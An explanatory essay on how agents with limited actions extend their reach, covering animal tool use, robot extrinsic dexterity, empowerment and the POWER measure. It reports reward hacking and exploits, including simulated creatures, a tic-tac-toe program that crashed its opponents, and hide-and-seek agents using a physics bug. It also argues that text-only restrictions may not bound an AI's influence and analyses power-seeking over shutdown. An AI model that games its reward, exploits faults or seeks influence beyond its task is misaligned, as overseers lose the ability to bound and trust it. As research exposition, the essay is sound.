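# How agents with few means of acting bring distant goals within reach

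## What does it mean for a goal to be out of an agent's reach?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts in an environment. The section *Agents* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives as examples a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, a lamp, a corporation and a computer program that buys and sells. Many agents can do very little directly. An arm bolted to a workbench can close its gripper on what is in front of it, and a chatbot can send text. Such agents can still sometimes reach a goal that no single action of theirs would achieve, by first changing the situation until one action is enough. A patient in a hospital bed who wants water from across the room presses a call button, waits for the nurse to bring it, and then lifts the glass.

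### Agents, actions and horizons

An agent acts through its actuators, which are any means by which it affects the world, such as a gripper, a motor or a text output. Actuators can be noisy, slow or broken, and Poole and Mackworth point out that an agent controls only the commands it sends to them. *Agents and Environments*, in a later edition of their book, lists speaking, displaying information and sending a post command to a website as actions, alongside steering and moving the links of an arm. A program that only writes therefore has an actuator in the same sense as a robot does.

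The usual mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks one action from its action set, the actions available at that step. The environment then produces a new state and a number, called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

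One of the chapter's examples is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait in either state, and when the charge is low it can also return to its base to recharge. When it waits, it stands still until someone brings it a can, so waiting works only if someone else acts. An intermediary is a person, animal or machine whose own actions extend an agent's influence.

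The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which an agent's choices are evaluated or rewarded. Some tasks end after a fixed number of steps. In others, a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 the agent is "myopic", in Sutton and Barto's word, and maximizes only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, it gives later rewards more weight. Horizons vary widely between ways of training language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes training on human preferences as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one, because the episode ends once the model has responded to a prompt and received a score. Training for agents that use tools over many turns has a longer horizon.

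### Direct reach, extended reach and reshaping

An agent's direct reach is the set of outcomes it can bring about with one action from its present situation. Its extended reach is the set it can bring about with a sequence of actions, including through objects and other agents. A narrow agent is one with few or weak actions. Its direct reach is usually small, but its extended reach may be small or large.

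In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), the cognitive scientist Kirsh draws a task as a network in which the points are states and the links between them are actions. A state is within direct reach if it is one link away, and within extended reach if some path leads to it. Sutton and Barto's golf example fits this picture. A player who may use only a putter, with perfect aim and a short range, cannot get from the tee to the hole in one stroke but can do it in six. No number of putts gets the ball out of a sand trap, because the network has no link leading out of the sand.

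An agent may also be more or less certain to reach a goal. In the formal framework of *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent can "ensure" an outcome if one of its choices produces that outcome whatever the environment does. Few plans that rely on other people would meet this standard (the nurse may be busy), so a probability is more useful. A standard one in system verification is step-bounded reachability, which *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability of reaching a goal state within n steps. The chains in that paper involve no choices. For systems in which an agent does choose, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) uses the highest such probability that any strategy achieves.

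Reshaping means first changing the situation so that a goal outside an agent's direct reach comes within it. The agent can move the target, for example by pulling a tablecloth to bring the salt closer, or move itself, by walking round the table. It can also change what its own actions do by using a tool, a structure or an intermediary. A stick lets the same sweep of the arm touch more, a ramp lets a push send an object all the way to its destination, and an assistant lets a spoken request get an errand done.

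In Kirsh's network, an agent that moves itself or the target follows existing links. A tool adds links, so that states once many steps apart become neighbours. Kirsh's example is a tray, which lets a person pick up several things in one action instead of several. Reshaping the environment helps, according to Kirsh, because no single design does well at every task. A creature built for speed on flat ground will probably be clumsy on rocks, but if it can make a path through them, its existing legs become good enough.

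Biologists draw similar distinctions. *How Individualized Niches Arise* proposes "niche construction" for organisms that change their environment, "niche choice" for those that select a different one, and "niche conformance" for those that alter their own bodies or behaviour in response to their environment. Niche choice corresponds to moving the agent, and niche construction covers most other kinds of reshaping. Niche conformance doesn't count as reshaping, because reshaping starts from the actuators the agent already has, and an animal that grows stronger has acquired a better one.

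### A fixed arm and a bell

In a small example, a fixed arm must fetch an object from a row of cells numbered 0 to 4. The object starts in cell 4, but the arm can grab only what is in cell 0. Its only other action is to ring a bell. Each time it rings, a helper moves the object one cell nearer with probability 0.9; otherwise the object stays where it is. Once the object is in cell 0, further rings change nothing. As an MDP, this has five states before the grab, one for each cell the object can be in, two actions, and a reward of 1 for grabbing the object.

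No single action can reach the goal. If the arm rings four times and then grabs, all four rings have to work, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If it rings six times before grabbing, at least four of the six have to work, and the chance of that is about 98% (0.531 for exactly six successes, plus 0.354 for five and 0.098 for four).

| Steps allowed, counting the grab | Best chance of getting the object |
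|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

These figures are step-bounded reachability probabilities, and one can compute them backwards from the grab. Write V(n, c) for the best chance of success with n steps left and the object in cell c. With the object in cell 0 and at least one step left, V is 1. With no steps left and the object not yet in the gripper, V is 0. Everywhere else

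V(n, c) = 0.9 · V(n − 1, c − 1) + 0.1 · V(n − 1, c),

since the ring either works or does not, and one step has gone either way.

The arm never acquires the means to reach into cell 4, but uses extra steps in place of the missing actuator. Extra steps can also make up for an unreliable helper. If each ring works only half the time, six rings and a grab succeed 34% of the time, and ten rings and a grab succeed 83% of the time. If the helper has gone home, ringing does nothing. The arm's extended reach therefore depends on both the arm and its surroundings, so an engineer who inspected only the arm could not determine it.

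The arm's time horizon matters just as much. An agent that earns credit only for what happens within four steps has no reason to ring the bell. Discounting has a similar, softer effect. At the start, the prospect of eventually grabbing the object is worth 0.63 with γ = 0.9 and 0.05 with γ = 0.5. If the arm could instead end the task at once by picking up a scrap worth 0.1, the agent with γ = 0.5 would take the scrap and the one with γ = 0.9 would ring the bell, although both have the same hardware and helper.

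### How ordinary this is

Nearly all goal-directed action has the same structure as the arm with its bell. The world can be pictured as a network of causes and effects, with a line drawn around the agent. The arrows going out across the line are the agent's actions. Two parts of the network are far apart if many layers of intermediate events lie between them. A manager who wants a full team in September types a job advertisement in March. People then read it, apply, turn up for interviews and resign from other jobs, all in layers the manager does not touch. One name for this is optimization at a distance. Even a bacterium swimming towards food is steering its later position, which its present movement affects only through the moments in between.

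Distance belongs in the definition of goal-directed action because very few objects push a distant part of the world towards a particular state, and those are the ones worth calling agents. A definition based only on an object's own behaviour would include everything, even a rock, since any object maximizes a score that rewards whatever it happens to do. One objection is that a goal about a distant outcome can always be turned into a score for the action at hand, as V does when it gives the first of six rings a value of 0.98. This could suggest that the agent is only ever optimizing its own next move. However, a score for an object's own behaviour can't always be turned back into a goal about a distant outcome, as the rock shows.

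George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* starts from a passage in which the philosopher Donald Davidson wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature." If that is right, humans too work through intermediate layers, and a narrow agent differs from a capable one in degree, because it needs more layers or has to leave more of the work to them.

### Where the agent ends

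All of this assumes a line between the agent and its environment, and where to draw it is a modelling choice. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as environment, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles fall outside the agent. They describe the boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control" and allow it to sit in different places for different purposes. In their example, a driver's actions could be pressing the pedals and turning the wheel, applying torque to the tyres, twitching muscles, or deciding where to go. Each choice gives a different action set and therefore a different direct reach. Likewise, if the line encloses the arm, the bell and the helper together, "fetch the object from cell 4" is a single action that usually works.

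Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can plausibly draw the boundary between nearly any agent and its surroundings in many places, and that important quantities change depending on where we draw it. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.

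Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, go further and doubt that real agents have a clean boundary between themselves and their environment. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Another character, Emmy, is inside the environment she is trying to change, is made of the same parts as everything else in it, and has no well-defined channels for input and output. Robots and programs are in Emmy's position. For example, the hum of the arm's motor might bring the helper over before any bell has rung, but an action set of "grab" and "ring" doesn't include humming.

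A poorly placed boundary between an agent and its environment can hide the agent's influence. Zhang and colleagues divide a language-model agent's actions into text, which in their formal model leaves the state of the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which can query tools or modify the environment. This division is convenient for training, but if a person reads the text and acts on it, the environment does change, through someone the model leaves out. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth count a diagnostic advisor as an agent even though its perceptions and actions go through human beings. The choice of boundary determines which actions count as the agent's own, but it doesn't affect what happens in the world. The object ends up in the gripper 98% of the time whether or not the helper counts as part of the machine.

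Reshaping is neither good nor bad in itself. A patient does it by pressing a call button, and a burglar does it by ringing the doorbell to get the owner to unlock the door. It matters for AI because developers often try to keep a system safe by restricting its actions, tools or outputs, for instance by letting it send only text. This limits what the system can bring about only to the extent that a small action set means small influence. The bell example gives some reason to doubt that it does, since two actions were enough to fetch an object from four cells away, but the sand trap and the absent helper show that a small action set sometimes does limit what an agent can achieve. Researchers have tried to measure influence in several ways, including empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, and bits of optimization, which measure how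 far an outcome has narrowed compared with what would have happened by default.

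## How do animals and robots with limited bodies bring objects within reach?

The fixed arm and its bell were an invented case, but in January 1914 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set a similar problem for real animals. He put six young chimpanzees in a room with smooth walls and nailed fruit to the roof, about two metres up and out of their reach. A wooden box, 50 by 40 by 30 centimetres, stood in the middle of the floor.

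### Boxes under hanging fruit

In *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), Köhler describes how six chimpanzees all leapt at fruit placed overhead and missed. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up jumping and paced about. He then stopped in front of a box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed on and jumped again. He got the fruit five minutes after it was put up and only a few seconds after he stopped at the box. The next day the box stood five metres away, and Sultan dragged it almost directly under the fruit before jumping. The box raised the point he jumped from by 30 to 50 centimetres, depending on which side it stood on, which was enough for him to reach the fruit.

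An animal that has used a box once may still fail to use it again. Another young chimpanzee, Koko, took less than a quarter of an hour to fetch a box and reach fruit on a wall. A few minutes later, Köhler moved the fruit about three metres along the wall. Koko dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short, looked puzzled and then knocked the box about in a rage. In later tests he tried an old shoe and other substitutes for a stick, and he attacked the box again. He didn't use the box properly again until nineteen days after his first success, but from then on he kept the method. The fruit had been within Koko's extended reach throughout, since he could get it with a short sequence of actions like one he had already carried out, but he couldn't find that sequence again.

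When fruit hung too high for one box, the chimpanzees had to stack two, a task Köhler divides into two problems. The first is to see that the second box should go on top of the first, and the chimpanzees tended to solve it suddenly, after a long pause. The second is to make the upper box stay put, which they managed only by turning, pulling and tipping it until it happened to stop wobbling. Sultan once tried to climb a box that was balancing on one corner. Köhler concluded that chimpanzees have "practically no statics", meaning almost none of the everyday feeling for balance that children begin to develop at about three. Their agility made up for some of this. They shifted their arms and trunk as the stack swayed, and a three-box tower built by a chimpanzee called Grande stood only while her weight held it together. After each of four animals had first stacked two boxes alone, Köhler stacked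 them for it three or four times as encouragement.

Sultan used people too. He took the keeper by the hand, pulled him under the fruit and climbed onto his shoulder. Sultan needed only the keeper's height, so the keeper was closer to a box than to an intermediary here.

### Stones in a tube of water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises to its beak. Several teams have turned the story into an experiment with floating food. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) tested six wild-caught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. In the first task, a cube of meat on a cork floated 12 millimetres below the lowest point each bird could reach. Each stone raised the water by 3 or 4 millimetres, so three or four stones brought the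 meat within reach.

New Caledonian crows are not known to drop stones into water in the wild, so the team first trained them to drop stones down a dry tube onto a collapsing platform. Each bird then had 20 trials on each task, but two lost interest before the end.

| Choice | Effect of each object | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | Water rises 3–4 mm; sand does not | 6 | Preferred the water |
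| Sinking or floating objects | 6 mm; no useful rise | 6 | Preferred sinking objects |
| Solid or hollow objects | 7 mm; 2 mm | 5 | Preferred solid objects |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | 8 mm; 2 mm | 5 | Failed |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | Only the wide tube can bring the food within reach | 4 | Preferred the high water |
| U-tube with a hidden connection | Only one outer tube raises the food | 4 | Failed |

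In the U-tube task, the food floats in a middle tube that is too narrow for stones. A hidden pipe connects the middle tube to one of two outer tubes, which have different coloured marks. Dropping a stone into the connected outer tube raises the food in the middle tube with no visible cause.

The birds lost little by failing to prefer the narrow tube, because they had enough blocks to get the food from either one. Twelve blocks lay on the table, and bringing the food within reach took two blocks in the narrow tube or at least six in the wide one.

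Researchers disagree about whether the birds understand something about why the water rises or simply repeat whatever last brought the food closer. *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) reports evidence that simple association is not the whole explanation. The crows quickly learned to choose objects that worked, and some discarded useless ones before seeing what these did to the water. But they did not learn to choose correctly when the link between object and food was arbitrary. Eurasian jays, members of the same family, failed the U-tube in an earlier study that Jelbert and colleagues describe. A bird relying only on feedback should have been able to pass it, because each correct stone visibly raises the food.

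Other results weaken this argument. Later in 2014, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues altered the tasks and, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, reported the first evidence of any non-human animal solving the U-tube task and telling apart tubes of different volumes. The earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to the apparatus as to the birds. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* adds that crows, unlike children, are influenced by their preferences for particular objects. A crow that preferred heavy rubber blocks would pass the sinking-objects task without knowing anything about water. The samples are also small. In the jay study, according to *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*, two of the four birds learned over 15 trials to prefer water to sawdust, and the other two showed no interest.

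The evidence suggests that these birds quickly learn which objects raise the food when they can see how the apparatus works, but it is unclear whether they understand why. They don't need to understand it to reach the food in a given tube, because a sinking stone raises the water whatever the bird believes. With an unfamiliar apparatus, though, a bird that understood displacement could choose correctly on its first try. Humans take years to develop this understanding. In a related task, a child can pour water into a tube to raise a floating peanut (some great apes spit water in). Few four-year-olds think of this, but up to 75% of eight-year-olds do, according to *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks*.

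### A gripper and a wall

A simple robot gripper with two flat fingers that open and close cannot pick up a large flat box lying on a table. The box is too wide to grasp from above, and the table blocks the lower finger from the side. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained a robot arm to pick up such a box by using a wall. Roboticists use the term "extrinsic dexterity" for skills that extend what a hand can do by using outside contacts, gravity or the motion of the arm.

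Zhou and Held placed the box in a bin. In a typical successful attempt, the gripper presses its upper finger against the side of the box and pushes the box against the bin's wall. The box can't slide any further, so it tilts. Once the lower fingertip is underneath, the gripper lets the box drop onto that finger, adjusts its position and closes. If the gripper instead uses its lower finger to scoop the box up, it can't get the box between its fingers. Versions of the system that tried this during training usually got stuck.

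The arm learned all this by trial and error in simulation, in 20-second attempts. Its reward at each step depended on how far the gripper was from the target grasp, in both position and angle. A penalty for any part of the target grasp below the table top also encouraged the arm to tilt the box, but no part of the reward was based on the wall. Without the penalty, the gripper was more likely to settle close to the blocked grasp and leave the box where it was.

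With the walls in place, the simulated arm reached a 100% success rate in fewer than 4,000 attempts. When Zhou and Held removed the walls and retrained it, the rate was 0%, and the arm pushed the box off the table. This shows that the method depends on having something to push against. Other robots use the edge of a table instead of a wall, sliding flat objects until one side sticks out.

How well a robot uses a wall also depends on how its controller was trained. Zhou and Held moved the trained controllers to a real arm without further training and made ten attempts on each of ten test cases. With the same gripper and wall, a controller trained in a single simulated environment succeeded 33% of the time, while one trained with boxes of varying size, density and friction succeeded 78% of the time. The second controller was trained only on boxes, but it also succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts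 across three test cases with a bottle and plastic food containers.

More recent systems report higher success rates or use the surroundings in new ways. *Leveraging Extrinsic Dexterity for Occluded Grasping on Grasp Constraining Walls* (2025) reports an average success rate of 90% on a real arm with a two-finger gripper, including on bottles and a round object, whose curved sides make it hard to keep contact. This rate is not directly comparable with Zhou and Held's because the objects and walls differ. In most such work, the robot uses a surface to move an object and then lifts it away. *IORA* (2026) instead computes grasps in which the supporting surface continues to bear part of the load, so that the surface and the hand together resist disturbances to the object.

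In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a version of Sultan's problem. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, had to reach an object on a high shelf by standing on something. Its options included a laundry basket, milk crates, a small table and an exercise step. In a second task, a fixed arm had to pull in an object from outside its workspace with a cane, a selfie stick or a similar object. The system starts from a tool the robot can already use. It varies the tool's length, angle, weight and other features in simulation, records which changes make the task fail, and then searches for an object with the features that matter.

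The system identified suitable platforms 66.7% of the time and suitable pulling tools 90% of the time. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model that chose from a picture, scored 0% on platforms and 20% on pulling tools. An existing vision model matched the system's 66.7% on platforms. Methods that relied on appearance tended to choose objects, such as crowbars, that were too heavy for the arm. These rates measure how well the system chose a tool. In the shelf task, the robot did less than Sultan. It was programmed to walk forward, step onto whatever stood in the way and raise its arm, whereas Sultan also had to move the box.

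### Solutions that nobody planned

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects unexpected results from experiments with evolutionary algorithms, as reported by the researchers involved. These algorithms make varied copies of a program, keep the ones that score best and repeat. In one experiment, an algorithm searched for ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close itself, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a fast sweep that hit the box at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them.

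Another arm in the collection had to reach points in midair, but a bug had switched off the main motor that turned it. The arm slowly bent its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that its inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab a nearby object or lock one in place, but had no action for jumping or climbing. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise. The seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

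After about 25 million games of hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Some 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. After only another 10 million games, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The agents used boxes and ramps to gain cover and height that they couldn't get from their own actions alone. Locking the ramps shows that an agent can also change its surroundings to limit what another agent can reach.

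After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first. Riding worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a box cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the box as hard as their hands pull.

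Zhou and Held hoped for the wall manoeuvre and built the bin to make it possible. The forced gripper surprised the researchers, and the hide-and-seek agents discovered the use of ramps for themselves, but as described, neither solution depends on an error in the simulated physics. Box riding does, as do several cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection. In one, simulated creatures shot into the air when two corners of their bodies touched in a certain way. Trying a solution on a real machine is a good way to check whether it depends on such an error, especially if it relies on contact, which simulators often get wrong. Zhou and Held had to adjust their simulator because it sometimes produced unrealistic contacts, so their 78% on a real arm is better evidence than their 100% in simulation.

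Simulated agents can find solutions their designers did not want even when the physics is sound. When the computer scientist Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, some grew tall and fell over. This was reward hacking, because the fault lay in the measure rather than in the simulated gravity. Programs can also exploit faults outside a simulator. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one program, which could act only by naming a square, won many games by choosing extremely distant squares. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed.

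### Surroundings that make the task simpler

In most of these experiments, the researchers had prepared the scene. Köhler left a box in the room, Jelbert and colleagues laid stones beside the tubes, and Zhou and Held chose a bin rather than a bare table. Agre and Horswill explain in *Lifeworld Analysis* how such preparation simplifies an agent's task. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the customary activities there, so a chef and a mechanic standing in the same kitchen have different lifeworlds. Much of the order in a lifeworld saves people from having to think. For example, shoppers do not need to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, because every shop has a dairy section that they can recognize from a distance.

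Agre and Horswill's main example is Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. It can make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast in overlapping stages, although it stores no plan and no record of what it has done. At each tick it picks a food that is already under way and looks up the next action in a table. If the action needs a tool that is dirty, Toast cleans the tool. Otherwise it carries out the action.

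This works because of how the objects in the kitchen behave. Ingredients pass through a fixed chain of states. An egg, for instance, goes

fresh → broken → beaten → cooked → burnt,

and only one action leads out of each state. The whole policy for an egg is to do nothing if it is in the goal state and otherwise to take the only action available. Tools are different, because Toast can return them to a ready state without disturbing anything else. Agre and Horswill prove that a problem with tools of this kind reduces to one in which the tools are always ready, and then to one with no tools at all. Cooking an egg becomes a matter of moving one object along a line.

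Toast still has to distinguish the egg it is cooking from the others. In one version, eggs in use stay on the counter or in the pan and the rest stay in the refrigerator, so any egg Toast sees in front of it is one to work on. To cook two eggs, it turns back and forth between two work areas. The eggs' positions make up for the program's lack of memory, much as the box made up for Sultan's lack of height. The bin simplifies the gripper's task in a similar way, because its wall stops a pushed box that would skid across an open table.

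Toast has to maintain this arrangement by washing its tools, and it would treat a stray egg on the counter as part of an order. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as burning an egg. Another limit, which Agre and Horswill acknowledge, is that their analysis assumes people use things in customary ways. In practice people improvise, for instance by prying open a lid with a spoon handle. Sultan improvised when he first climbed on the box, but Toast could not do the same because its table of actions is fixed.

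## How is an agent's control over its future measured?

Sultan's box and the gripper's wall each helped with a particular goal. People also value options they have no use for yet. Most would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses this example to introduce a measure, also called empowerment, of how prepared an agent is for whatever it may later want to do. The measure dates from 2005 and gives, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later observe.

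### Information in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is the average uncertainty about X before anyone observes it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely cards has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

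Observing one thing often reduces the uncertainty about another. Write H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once someone has observed Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

If two of the four cards are red and two are black, learning the colour of the drawn card reduces the uncertainty about which card it is from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between colour and card is 1 bit.

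Engineers treat a telephone line as a channel that turns an input X into an output Y, perhaps with noise. The mutual information between X and Y measures how much information gets through. It depends on both the line and the sender, since a sender who always transmits the same symbol conveys nothing. The channel capacity is the maximum mutual information over all choices of input probabilities.

For empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions, A, and the output is what the agent's sensors register at the end of it, S. The agent's n-step empowerment is

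max I(A; S),

where the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of these sequences, because empowerment measures only what it could bring about.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. The four moves reliably lead to four different cells, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A fifth action that led to one of the same cells would not increase its empowerment.

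Noise lowers empowerment. If each move goes to the intended cell 90% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random, empowerment falls to 1.37 bits. It falls to 0.21 bits if moves go to the intended cell half the time, and to zero at 25%, because the agent is then equally likely to end up in any of the four cells whichever move it chooses.

As another example, suppose the fixed arm with the bell has a sensor that shows only where the object is. Ringing once from the starting position brings the object one cell nearer if the helper responds, and closing the empty gripper leaves the object where it was.

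| How often the helper responds | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.76 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0.32 bits |
| Never | 0 bits |

Over five steps, with a helper who always responds, the arm can leave the object in any of the five cells or end up holding it. These six outcomes give an empowerment of 2.58 bits. Like extended reach, empowerment depends on the agent's surroundings and horizon as well as its actuators.

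### One controller in three bodies

Salge and colleagues wanted to know what an agent would build if it had no task and acted only to increase its empowerment. They put it in a simulated world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. The agent had twelve actions: moving in one of four directions, reaching in one of six directions to pick up a block or put one down, destroying the block it was carrying, and doing nothing. Blocks stayed where the agent put them, even in midair, but the agent fell if nothing was under it.

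At each turn, the controller tried all twelve actions in an exact model of the world. From each resulting situation, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where the agent ended up. It then chose the action with the highest count. The controller used samples because there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, too many to check. In a deterministic world, one successful sequence is enough to show that the agent can reach a place, but a sample still misses some places. If one random sequence in a thousand leads to a given place, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including that place.

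Salge and colleagues ran the same controller in three bodies, for 1,000 turns each. A body that could climb one block at a time usually dug down first, then used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying body dug down through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, often leaving only the corners standing. A body that could neither fly nor climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

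The controller counted the places that a body could reach with its own actions, and nothing in it referred to stairs or shafts. The value of a block therefore depended on what the body could do with it. The climber could use a block as a step up to places that had been too high, while for the flyer it was an obstacle filling a space it could have occupied.

Salge and colleagues tested how well each agent's world suited the other bodies by estimating, at each turn, the empowerment those bodies would have had in the same spot. The climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700. By then it was standing at the top of its staircase, where either of the others would have had less empowerment. The flyer's world also suited the other two badly. The non-climber's world, which it had left almost untouched, was an exception. It gave the climber and the flyer more empowerment than it gave the non-climber,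 though less than they had in the worlds they built for themselves.

In another experiment, a stream of lava separated the climber from a larger area. Touching lava killed the agent. Because a dead agent's moves have no effect, it can end up in only one place, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. The controller therefore avoided lava without an explicit penalty for dying. Nearly every agent first built a bridge by taking a block from one space back from the edge and putting it over the middle of the stream, then walked across.

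The controller built the bridge even though it only compared situations one action away. It scored each situation using random sequences of 15 further actions. Once the agent was holding a block, it placed the block over the lava and crossed in some of these sequences, so picking up a block raised the score before there was a bridge. Placing the block over the lava raised the score again because many more sequences then led across.

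When lava spread over the ground from a far corner instead, chance differences between the samples led the agents to different solutions. Most stood on a raised block. Others dug a cave and covered the entrance, or held back the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. A designer could also have trained an agent to avoid lava by penalizing contact with it, but that penalty alone would not have led the agent to enlarge its cave. The experiments show that seeking options can be enough to make an agent reshape its surroundings. They don't show how well this would work elsewhere, because these agents had a perfect model of a tiny world without chance events.

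### Weaknesses of the measure

The non-climber's score was too high because it included underground places that the agent could have dug down to but never climbed back out of. The agent kept its score high by not using most of the options that raised it. Salge and colleagues mention a stricter version, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return to its starting point. Some penalties for side effects also depend on what an agent can still reach.

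Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. The agent on the grid has 2 bits of empowerment only if it knows where it is. If it has no idea, it can't predict what its sensors will show after any move, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. The block-world controller counted only the agent's location, so it built things that helped the agent get around. In earlier work that Salge and colleagues describe, agents whose sensors measured how many others were nearby stayed in groups, because their actions could change the reading only when others were around. The designer's choice of sensors therefore determines which kind of control the agent will seek.

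An agent also needs a model of its surroundings, and a poor model distorts the result. An unexplored place may look as unpredictable as a truly noisy one, so an agent that maximizes empowerment may avoid a place it should explore.

Empowerment is hard to compute far ahead because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and the sampling method that Salge and colleagues used does not carry over to noisy worlds. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) replaces action sequences with a fixed set of K skills, each of which is a policy. It estimates where each skill leads from recorded steps (a state, an action and the next state), so the agent doesn't have to try the skills out. Like the recursion for the arm and its bell, this one builds up a long-run figure one step at a time. The fixed set of skills limits empowerment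 to log₂ K bits. For example, an agent with 16 skills can select at most 16 different futures, which is 4 bits.

A deeper weakness of empowerment is that it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Ten doors to ten empty cupboards give an agent as much empowerment as ten doors to ten different careers, as long as the agent can tell the cupboards apart.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals in by taking an average over many of them. They treat a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a reward to each state, and choose a probability distribution over such functions. Their measure, written POWER in capitals, is

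POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s could collect under R, and E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms. For the table, each state's reward is assumed to be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Empowerment here is the same over one step as over longer horizons.

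| Position | Empowerment | POWER, as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| In a room with two states, only one of which the agent can stay in | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| In a room with two states, either of which it can stay in | 1 bit | 0.67 |

After shutting down, the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states picks the better one, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. If it can stay in only one of them and the other is better, it has to keep leaving the better state and coming back. Empowerment is the same for both rooms because in each the agent can choose which state to end in.

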